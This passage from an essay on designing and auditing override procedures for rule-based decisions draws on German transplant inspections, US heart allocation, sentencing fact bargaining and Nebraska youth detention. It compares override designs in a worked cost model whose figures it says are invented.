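Since 2013, improper documentation has been a crime in Germany, and a committee that includes doctors not involved in the patient's care decides who joins the waiting list. The doctors treating a patient no longer have access to Eurotransplant's database, and in most hospitals only transplant coordinators enter the data. Inspectors review each programme about every three years, on site or in writing, even when they suspect nothing. A confidential office also accepts anonymous tips.

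Since 2015, doctors have also been able to request an exception to the six-month alcohol rule in urgent cases. The rule previously allowed no exceptions, and a significant number of the violations had involved it. Some doctors may have broken it because they had no lawful way to help a patient for whom the rule was unfair. An override path can therefore reduce falsification if it is quick enough for dying patients.

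The first inspections uncovered problems in some heart and lung programmes as well. In a press release on the latest results, Bundesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025 der Überwachungskommission und der Prüfungskommission* (2025), the chief inspector says his team found no sign of manipulation or systematic violations. The full report, Bundesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025* (2025), is less reassuring. It covers 58 programmes and the records of 914 patients, most of whom received transplants between 2019 and 2021.

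Only half of the 16 heart programmes had registered their patients mostly correctly. The others had faults, some serious, in their requests for high-urgency status, and some had put patients on the list without the required committee decision. The inspectors concluded that one hospital had systematically disregarded the rules, and they feared that its patients had gained an advantage. Yet the report's tables show zero violations for every programme, because they count only cases that inspectors referred to prosecutors.

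Small samples can also miss false records. For most of the kidney programmes, inspectors checked ten records. If 5% of a programme's records were false, ten chosen at random would include a false one only about 40% of the time.

### Treatment that raises a patient's priority

A doctor can also raise a patient's priority without recording anything false. Liver specialists told Rehsmann that they plan cancer treatment with the transplant rules in mind, because a patient whose tumours become too small or too large loses the extra points. They may also delay treating failing kidneys, since kidney failure raises the score.

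US heart allocation leaves more room for manipulation. No laboratory test can accurately rank heart patients by urgency, so the ranking relies on how intensively hospitals treat them, as UChicago Medicine's *Hospitals given latitude to select heart transplant candidates* explains. Under the tiers in *Recent advances in heart transplantation*, certain intravenous heart drugs qualify a patient for status 3. A balloon pump, which doctors thread into the main artery to help the heart move blood, qualifies a patient for the more urgent status 2. Doctors can therefore move a patient ahead of everyone in status 3 by replacing the drugs with a pump.

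*Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy* (Ran, Chung and Anderson, 2021) compared about 4,500 patients listed after the 2018 rules took effect with a similar number listed two years earlier. The expected share of the later group in status 1 or 2 with a mechanical device was 7.0%, but the actual share was 25.5%. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, 91 of 96 hospitals listed significantly more patients at high priority than expected. The excess ranged from 4.8% to 50.4%.

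Balloon pumps account for much of the change in treatment. Among high-urgency patients who were not on a heart-lung machine, the share with a pump rose from 12% to 42%, according to *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* covers patients whose heart conditions such devices generally do not help. These patients also seem to have reached status 2 through balloon pumps, even though the network had created exceptions for them. An exception path does not protect the rule's inputs if changing the treatment is quicker or more certain to work than requesting an exception.

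Strategy and need are hard to separate because the same decision can reflect both. A doctor may believe that a heart pump will keep a failing patient alive, and also know that it will get the patient a donor heart sooner. If the pump shortens the wait enough, it may be the best choice for that patient even if it does little good itself. But it doesn't increase the supply of hearts, so if every hospital does the same, patients take on the risks of the pump and the ranking becomes a less reliable guide to who is sickest.

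In the study of high-urgency patients, the share who died while waiting fell from 19% to 7%, but this doesn't show that the later patients were less sick. The wait also fell, from 71 days to 19. That is a larger proportional drop than the drop in deaths, so the shorter wait alone could explain the improvement.

A better test would compare transplant candidates with equally sick patients who are not candidates. If pump use rises only among the candidates, the ranking is probably influencing treatment. The network could also rely more on measurements taken before treatment starts, such as blood pressure and how much blood the heart pumps. According to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, the 2018 rules partly did this by adding standard definitions of conditions such as cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot supply enough blood.

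### Facts that both sides agree to change

In court, a defendant and a prosecutor would normally expose each other's false statements. They have less reason to do so if both want a guilty plea and the true facts would lead to a longer sentence than either will accept.

Schulhofer and Nagel interviewed 34 prosecutors, ten probation officers and two judges in four federal districts in 1988 and early 1989, when many judges still refused to apply the new sentencing guidelines. Most cases followed the guidelines. In others, the lawyers agreed on facts that produced a lower sentencing range. Defendants in one case had planned to steal "six bricks" of cocaine from a car that held six kilograms, but said they had expected six pounds. The prosecutor, who admitted that six kilograms would have been easy to prove at trial, accepted this in return for a guilty plea. This lowered the offence level by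 four and avoided a mandatory minimum sentence.

Schulhofer and Nagel could not estimate how often this happened, because they had not chosen the districts at random and the situation was changing quickly. Criminal Legal News cites a pre-*Booker* study in which lawyers got around the guidelines in 20% to 30% of cases. That range probably includes other methods, such as dropping charges, so bargaining over facts alone would have been less common.

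Asking officials directly whether they bend the facts is a poor way to find out. Most of the prosecutors interviewed denied it, and several said they would never drop a gun charge without approval. But when the researchers asked about particular cases, the same people described doing that. Auditors should choose the files first, then ask officials to explain them.

As an independent check, the guidelines required a probation officer to investigate each case and report the facts to the judge. This worked fairly well when lawyers agreed to lie outright about drug quantities, and they soon learned that such agreements would fail. It worked badly on vaguer questions, such as whether a defendant had played a minor role. If an officer reported an aggravating fact, the prosecutor could tell the judge that the government was unable to prove it. Judges were reluctant to accept a fact that both sides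 denied, and one officer described leaving court feeling like "the only fool in that courtroom".

An independent investigator therefore needs the power to call witnesses and obtain a ruling, even if both sides object. The institution should also make its open override procedure usable. Prosecutors could ask for a lower sentence for a defendant who had given substantial help, but some changed the charges instead because the judge might refuse the request or reduce the sentence too much. Changing the charges gave them more control over the result.

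### Checking the inputs

An institution cannot verify every fact, so it should start by working out how much each one can change the result and how easy it is to fake. The dialysis entry in the German score deserved far more attention than it got, because a single false report could add 11 points.

The best source for a fact is someone who gains nothing from it. A laboratory outside the hospital could send blood results straight to the allocation system, so that the surgeon's team never handles the figures. Giving data entry to a coordinator in the same hospital is a weaker safeguard, because the surgeon may still have influence over the coordinator's career. Someone independent should also draw the blood, because otherwise the laboratory may accurately measure a sample that has been mixed with urine.

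Records kept for another purpose also help inspectors check reported facts. Deutscher Bundestag's *Überprüfung der Transplantationszentren in Deutschland durch die Prüfungskommission* (2014) describes how the first inspections of German transplant centres worked. Eurotransplant's data were used to flag patients whose hospitals had reported dialysis despite normal creatinine, and any change in blood values that moved the score by more than five points. Inspectors then compared the dialysis claims with treatment logs and bills. They usually gave hospitals only a day's notice, which left little time to fabricate missing records.

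Old records cannot show what was in a patient's blood, so the institution should also repeat some measurements at random while the patient is waiting. If it retests 5% of patients within a day, a hospital that falsifies one patient's sample has a 5% chance of being caught, and one that falsifies 20 has a 64% chance. Retesting will not expose a doctor who has given the patient a blood-thinning drug, because the second sample will also clot slowly. The laboratory would have to test for the drug itself.

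If a rule has a threshold, auditors can check whether too many cases fall just on the favourable side of it, like the Hungarian contracts that clustered just below the limit for auctions. In Germany, a patient with a single liver tumour could qualify for extra points if it measured between 2 and 5 centimetres. Suppose auditors collect scans showing tumours of 1.8 to 2.1 centimetres and find that the recorded size is at least 2.0 for 55 of 100 patients not seeking a transplant, but for 75 of 100 transplant candidates. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

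Auditors need the comparison group because doctors often round to whole numbers, which produces a cluster at 2.0 even if everyone is honest. They also need the scans of patients who never applied, since hospitals have no reason to apply for patients whose tumours are too small. Even then, a cluster is only a reason to examine the original images, because doctors may have waited until a growing tumour qualified. The test also misses large lies, such as a false dialysis report that raises a score from 23 to 34, so auditors still need the check for sudden jumps.

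### Controlling changes to the rule

Someone who can edit a rule's weights or thresholds can favour certain patients without falsifying anyone's data. Suppose an allocation formula gives five points to patients who live near the donor hospital. Raising this to ten would move all the nearby patients up the waiting list without creating an entry in the override log. Refitting a risk score to new data, or redefining a term such as "dialysis", can have the same effect.

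Rules need to change, sometimes often. The German Medical Association's latest inspection report lists nine amendments to the transplant guidelines between February 2019 and September 2023, with the date each took effect. Inspectors need these dates to judge a hospital by the rule that applied at the time. An institution should keep every old version and record which one it used to decide each case.

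Before approving a change to the rule, the body responsible should rerun a year of past cases under both the old and new versions. Suppose the new weights would have given organs to 40 patients who didn't receive them, and 30 of those patients were at a hospital with only a tenth of the patients on the list. There may be a good medical reason, but the people proposing the change should have to give it, and no one connected to that hospital should vote on the change.

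The people who propose a change should not be able to approve it alone, and a third person should install it. A waiting period gives others time to object, as it does with an individual override, and is easier to justify here because fewer people need an immediate answer. The new version should normally apply only to decisions made after it takes effect, so that nobody can use it to rescue an applicant whose case has already failed.

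Inspectors can help find faults in the rule, but they should not control it. Eight of the 18 inspectors in the first German liver inspections also belonged to the medical association's standing committee on transplants, which drafts the guidelines. Their experience was useful, but people who helped write a rule may be slow to conclude that it is at fault. Inspectors could report faults to the committee without voting on amendments.

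Finally, someone outside the technical team should regularly run test cases through the live system and compare the results with those the approved formula gives. The tests should include cases just above and below each threshold, and the people who maintain the software should not know in advance which cases the tester will use.

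## Comparing the designs in one worked example

A hypothetical agency decides 10,000 applications a year by formula. The formula gets 300 of them wrong, and each error costs $10,000. Another 500 applicants get the right result but would pay for an improper override. Each improper override would do $20,000 of harm. As in the earlier bribery example, the applicants' stakes average $10,000, and an official who faces a 5% chance of a $100,000 penalty will want a bribe of at least $5,000.

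All of these figures are invented. They illustrate how each design trades off correcting errors against preventing bribery, but a real agency would need its own numbers to find out which design suits it.

### The yearly loss under each design

The agency's yearly loss is

L = $10,000 × U + $20,000 × B + W,

where U is the number of errors left uncorrected, B is the number of improper overrides that take effect, and W is the cost of making honest applicants wait. If a briber must pay a total of P dollars, the number who pay is 500 × e^(−P/10,000).

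**No overrides.** All 300 errors stand and nobody can buy an exception, so the loss is $3.0 million.

**One official** corrects 80% of the errors, and the remaining 60 cost $0.6 million. At a price of $5,000, about 303 people bribe her, and their overrides do $6.1 million of harm. The total is $6.7 million, more than twice the loss with no overrides.

**One official with publication.** Suppose publication doubles the chance of detection to 10%. The official then wants a $10,000 bribe, and 184 people pay. The loss is $4.3 million.

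**One official with a three-day delay.** People catch improper overrides at the rate used earlier (r = 0.5 per day), so 22% are still uncaught after three days. If the same 303 people pay, about 68 of their overrides take effect. The 240 applicants with justified overrides each lose $200 a day while they wait, or $144,000 in total. The loss is $2.1 million.

With a **four-of-five panel**, each reviewer approves 80% of good requests, as the single official does, but the panel approves only 74%, so 79 errors remain. The calculation assumes a briber must buy four votes, for $20,000. About 68 people do so, and the loss is again $2.1 million.

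**The panel with publication.** Four votes now cost $40,000, which only nine people will pay. The loss falls to $1.0 million.

**Review on appeal only, with publication.** Some people with good cases never appeal, so reviewers correct only 60% of the errors and leave 120 uncorrected. A briber must pay two people $10,000 each, and about 68 bribers do. The loss is $2.6 million.

| Design | Errors left | Improper overrides | Yearly loss | Error rate above which it beats no overrides |
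|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 300 | 0 | $3.0 million | – |
| One official | 60 | 303 | $6.7 million | 7.6% |
| One official with publication | 60 | 184 | $4.3 million | 4.6% |
| Appeal only, with publication | 120 | 68 | $2.6 million | 2.3% |
| Four-of-five panel | 79 | 68 | $2.1 million | 1.8% |
| One official with a three-day delay | 60 | 68 | $2.1 million | 1.8% |
| Four-of-five panel with publication | 79 | 9 | $1.0 million | 0.25% |

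The assumption about four votes is reasonable here. An applicant could buy three votes for $15,000 and hope that one of the two honest reviewers approves the request by mistake. If each has a 30% chance of doing so, the request passes 51% of the time, compared with 3% if the applicant bribes nobody. Raising the chance of approval by 48 percentage points is worth $15,000 only to someone with more than about $31,000 at stake, and anyone with that much at stake does better by buying the fourth vote as well.

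### What changes the ranking

The single official corrects 80% of the rule's errors, which saves $8,000 for each error the rule makes. Bribery costs $6.1 million regardless of the number of errors. Allowing her to override decisions is therefore better than banning overrides once the rule makes more than about 758 errors a year, or 7.6% of decisions. An agency whose rule makes that many errors should also try to improve the rule.

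The number of would-be bribers matters just as much. If there were fewer than about 198 instead of 500, the single official would do better than a ban. If there were fewer than 16, she would do better than even the panel with publication, because the panel refuses about 19 good requests that she would grant. An agency with honest staff and few decisions worth a bribe may therefore lose more from the good requests a panel refuses than it gains in protection.

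Better detection can also make overrides by a single official better than a ban, but only if the chance of detection is above 14.3%. Doubling it to 10% is not enough. Auditing a random fifth of overrides, as in the earlier example, would raise it to 14.5%, just above the threshold.

The panel's result depends on how its members behave. If discovering one bribe exposes all four, buying the votes costs about $74,000, almost nobody pays, and the panel's loss without publication falls to $0.8 million. But if a senior colleague can deliver all four votes for $5,000, the loss rises to $6.9 million, slightly more than with one official.

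The delay reduces the loss further if applicants foresee that most improper overrides will fail. Only those with more than about $22,400 at stake will then offer a bribe, and the loss falls to about $1.0 million, the same as for the panel with publication. The three-day delay is also shorter than the best delay under the earlier formula, which is 8.3 days. Waiting that long would cut the loss to $1.1 million even if the same people kept paying bribes.

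However, the official with a three-day delay does worse than a ban if people catch improper overrides at a rate below about 0.33 a day, or if each day of waiting costs an honest applicant more than about $1,450.

Adding every safeguard at once brings little further benefit, because few people are still willing to pay a bribe once the panel and publication are in place. Adding a three-day delay to those two would prevent $142,000 of harm but cost honest applicants $133,000 in waiting.

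The comparison omits honest mistakes. If the people who don't pay still apply, and each honest reviewer approves 30% of bad requests, the loss rises to about $7.8 million under the single official and to $1.3 million under the panel with publication.

It also omits the cost of review. If all 800 people apply, a five-member panel needs 3,200 more individual reviews than a single official. By the table's figures, the panel with publication remains better than the official with a delay if each review costs less than about $350. If applicants foresee the delay's effect, the official with a delay is cheaper at almost any cost per review.

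### Choosing a design

A designer should consider urgency first, because a panel or a delay is no use if the harm occurs before the override takes effect. The designer should then consider whether anyone can undo a bad override. The number of cases and who is harmed then determine who should do the checking.

| Circumstances | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Serious harm would occur within hours | An emergency bypass with a fixed trigger and independent review within days |
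| The applicant can wait, but a bad override would do permanent harm | A four-of-five panel with publication |
| The institution can recover most of the loss from a bad override | One official, with audits afterwards |
| There are thousands of similar requests | Correction of wrong inputs, and review on appeal for the rest |
| There are only a few requests a year | Reviewers shared with similar institutions, and an audit of every override |
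| An override moves identifiable people down a list | Notice to those people, a delay and someone to argue for them |
| The loss falls on public funds | An auditor who can challenge awards that are too high |
| Errors are rare and cheap, and bribery is likely | No individual overrides, if the law allows that, and regular amendments to the rule |

The same institution can use several of these designs. A housing authority might use a panel for transfers between flats, a delay when a transfer would move other families down the list, and a bypass for a tenant in immediate danger.

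A simpler design can be good enough when improper overrides can be reversed. Suppose the invented agency could recover enough money to reduce the harm from each improper override to $2,000. The loss would then fall to $1.2 million with the single official, compared with $0.8 million with the panel and publication. The panel's $0.4 million advantage would disappear if each of its extra reviews cost just $125.

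Canada also considers reversibility when setting safeguards for automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has described its impact levels as ranging from reversible and brief effects to irreversible and perpetual ones. The designer of an override should ask how reversible and lasting its effects would be for everyone affected, including anyone it displaces.

### Warning signs

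Four patterns should prompt an investigation: a rising override rate, overrides concentrated among a few deciders, vague reasons, and repeated requests from the same people. Nebraska's youth detention system had vague reasons and overrides concentrated among a few deciders, and its override rate was persistently high, though not rising.

When police in Nebraska want to detain a young person, a probation officer scores the case. The score produces a recommendation of release, release with conditions or detention, which the officer can override with a supervisor's approval. *Nebraska Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (RAI) Validation Study* (Hamilton, Hobbs and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,604 cases from July 2019 to June 2024. Probation officers overrode 40% of the recommendations, although another count in the study gives 32%. The rate ranged from 13% to 67% across districts. Overrides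 towards stricter treatment outnumbered the others by almost five to one.

Some of these overrides had little to do with the individual case. Officers said judges in certain districts expected them to detain anyone with a warrant, whatever the score. Other officers overrode the score because no shelter had a bed. The state could fix the first problem by changing the rule or the judges' practice, and the second by paying for more beds.

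Vague reasons made the overrides harder to check. Voices for Children, a Nebraska advocacy group, reports that in 2013–14 officers gave "other" as the reason for 65.8% of the overrides that led to detention. Their notes most often mentioned a risk of flight, which the score was already meant to measure. The scoring form also had a one-point "other" box, which officers ticked for about half of the young people. One officer described using it "if I need that one point for whatever I want". An auditor should therefore look for vague entries on the scoring form as well as in the overrides.

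To detect concentration, an auditor needs to compare people who handle similar cases. Suppose ten officials receive cases at random and grant 230 overrides between them, an average of 23 each. Chance alone would seldom take any of them above 37. If one official handles harder cases, the auditor should compare her with others whose cases are similarly hard. HRSA's *Sample Allocation Compliance Report* (2026) likewise compares an organisation's out-of-sequence rate with the national rate separately for each organ.

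An institution that counts requests only by applicant can easily miss repeat requesters, because one lawyer, hospital or paid adviser may file for many applicants. Suppose reviewers approve 30% of all requests, but one adviser wins 18 out of 30. An adviser would do that well by chance less than once in a thousand times. The adviser may just be choosing strong cases, so the auditor should recheck the evidence and see whether the same reviewers keep approving that adviser's requests.

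A very low override rate can also be a warning, because staff who rarely override may not be using their professional judgement. Hardyman and Austin (2021) make this point in *Objective Prison Classification*, a guide to the scores that US prisons use to set security levels. They recommend that staff override 5% to 15% of scores, with about half of the changes raising the security level and half lowering it. An even split is a useful check elsewhere only if people can challenge errors in both directions.

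### When to revise the rule

Published limits on overrides vary. Hamilton and colleagues cite a best-practice ceiling of 10% of cases for risk assessments. Models for Change's *Berks County Pennsylvania Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* gives a maximum of 15% to 20%, but only of the young people whose scores qualified them for release. In the county's test, officers detained 40% of this group. These limits come from detention and prisons, where the rules and stakes differ from those of a benefits office, so they are only a rough guide elsewhere.

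An institution that has measured its rule's errors can set a better limit on overrides. With the panel and publication, the invented agency should expect about 230 overrides a year, or 2.3% of decisions. It should investigate if the rate reaches 5%, which is more than the rule's known errors could justify. The agency should revise the rule if auditors find that most of the overrides were justified, and deal with the reviewers if most were improper.

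Suppose auditors confirm that 400 of 500 overrides were justified. Because the panel approves only 74% of good requests, the rule is probably making about 540 errors a year instead of 300. More than 100 people with good cases still get no correction, and a better rule could help them without requiring them to make a request.

An institution that doesn't know its rule's error rate should set a 10% limit at which it must revise the rule or explain publicly why it won't. A small office could reach 5% in a single year by chance, so it should combine several years of data before applying either limit.

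A temporary rise in overrides may be harmless when a rule is new. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), written for US bank examiners, accepts that overrides may increase until staff gain confidence in a new scoring system, but warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off score. The institution should set an end date for any allowance for extra overrides, perhaps six months after the new rule takes effect.

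Some faults justify revising the rule at a much lower override rate. If 20 justified overrides in a year are granted for the same reason, about 27 people with that problem probably applied and the panel refused seven of them. At $10,000 each, those refusals cost $70,000 a year, before counting anyone who never applied. The agency should amend the rule unless the amendment would cost more or create new errors.

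The quality of overrides matters as well as their number. Until April 2026, US bank regulators, including the FDIC, advised banks that a model often needs revision if overrides are frequent or consistently improve its results. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that advice. It advises banks to consider adjusting or rebuilding a model when its results persistently fall outside limits the bank has set. The new guidance is not enforceable, but both tests are sensible, and an agency can apply them to the outcomes in its override log.

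Nebraska's experience shows the harm in leaving a high override rate unexplained. An evaluation published by the Nebraska Supreme Court (2015) found that officers had overridden 45% of recommendations in 2013–14, but it still concluded that the tool appeared to predict accurately. A decade later, Hamilton and colleagues found that the tool predicted no better than chance. When they compared a young person who came back with a new case to one who did not, the tool had scored the one who came back as riskier only 47% of the time. When the researchers reweighted the tool's items and added age and sex, the figure rose to 67% on cases they had set aside for testing.

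They also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the officers' overrides made the predictions slightly worse. The score was right more often in the cases officers overrode than in the others, but still only 53% of the time, and this test left out anyone detained for more than three days. The state had good reason to replace the tool, but that did not show that its officers could do better without one.
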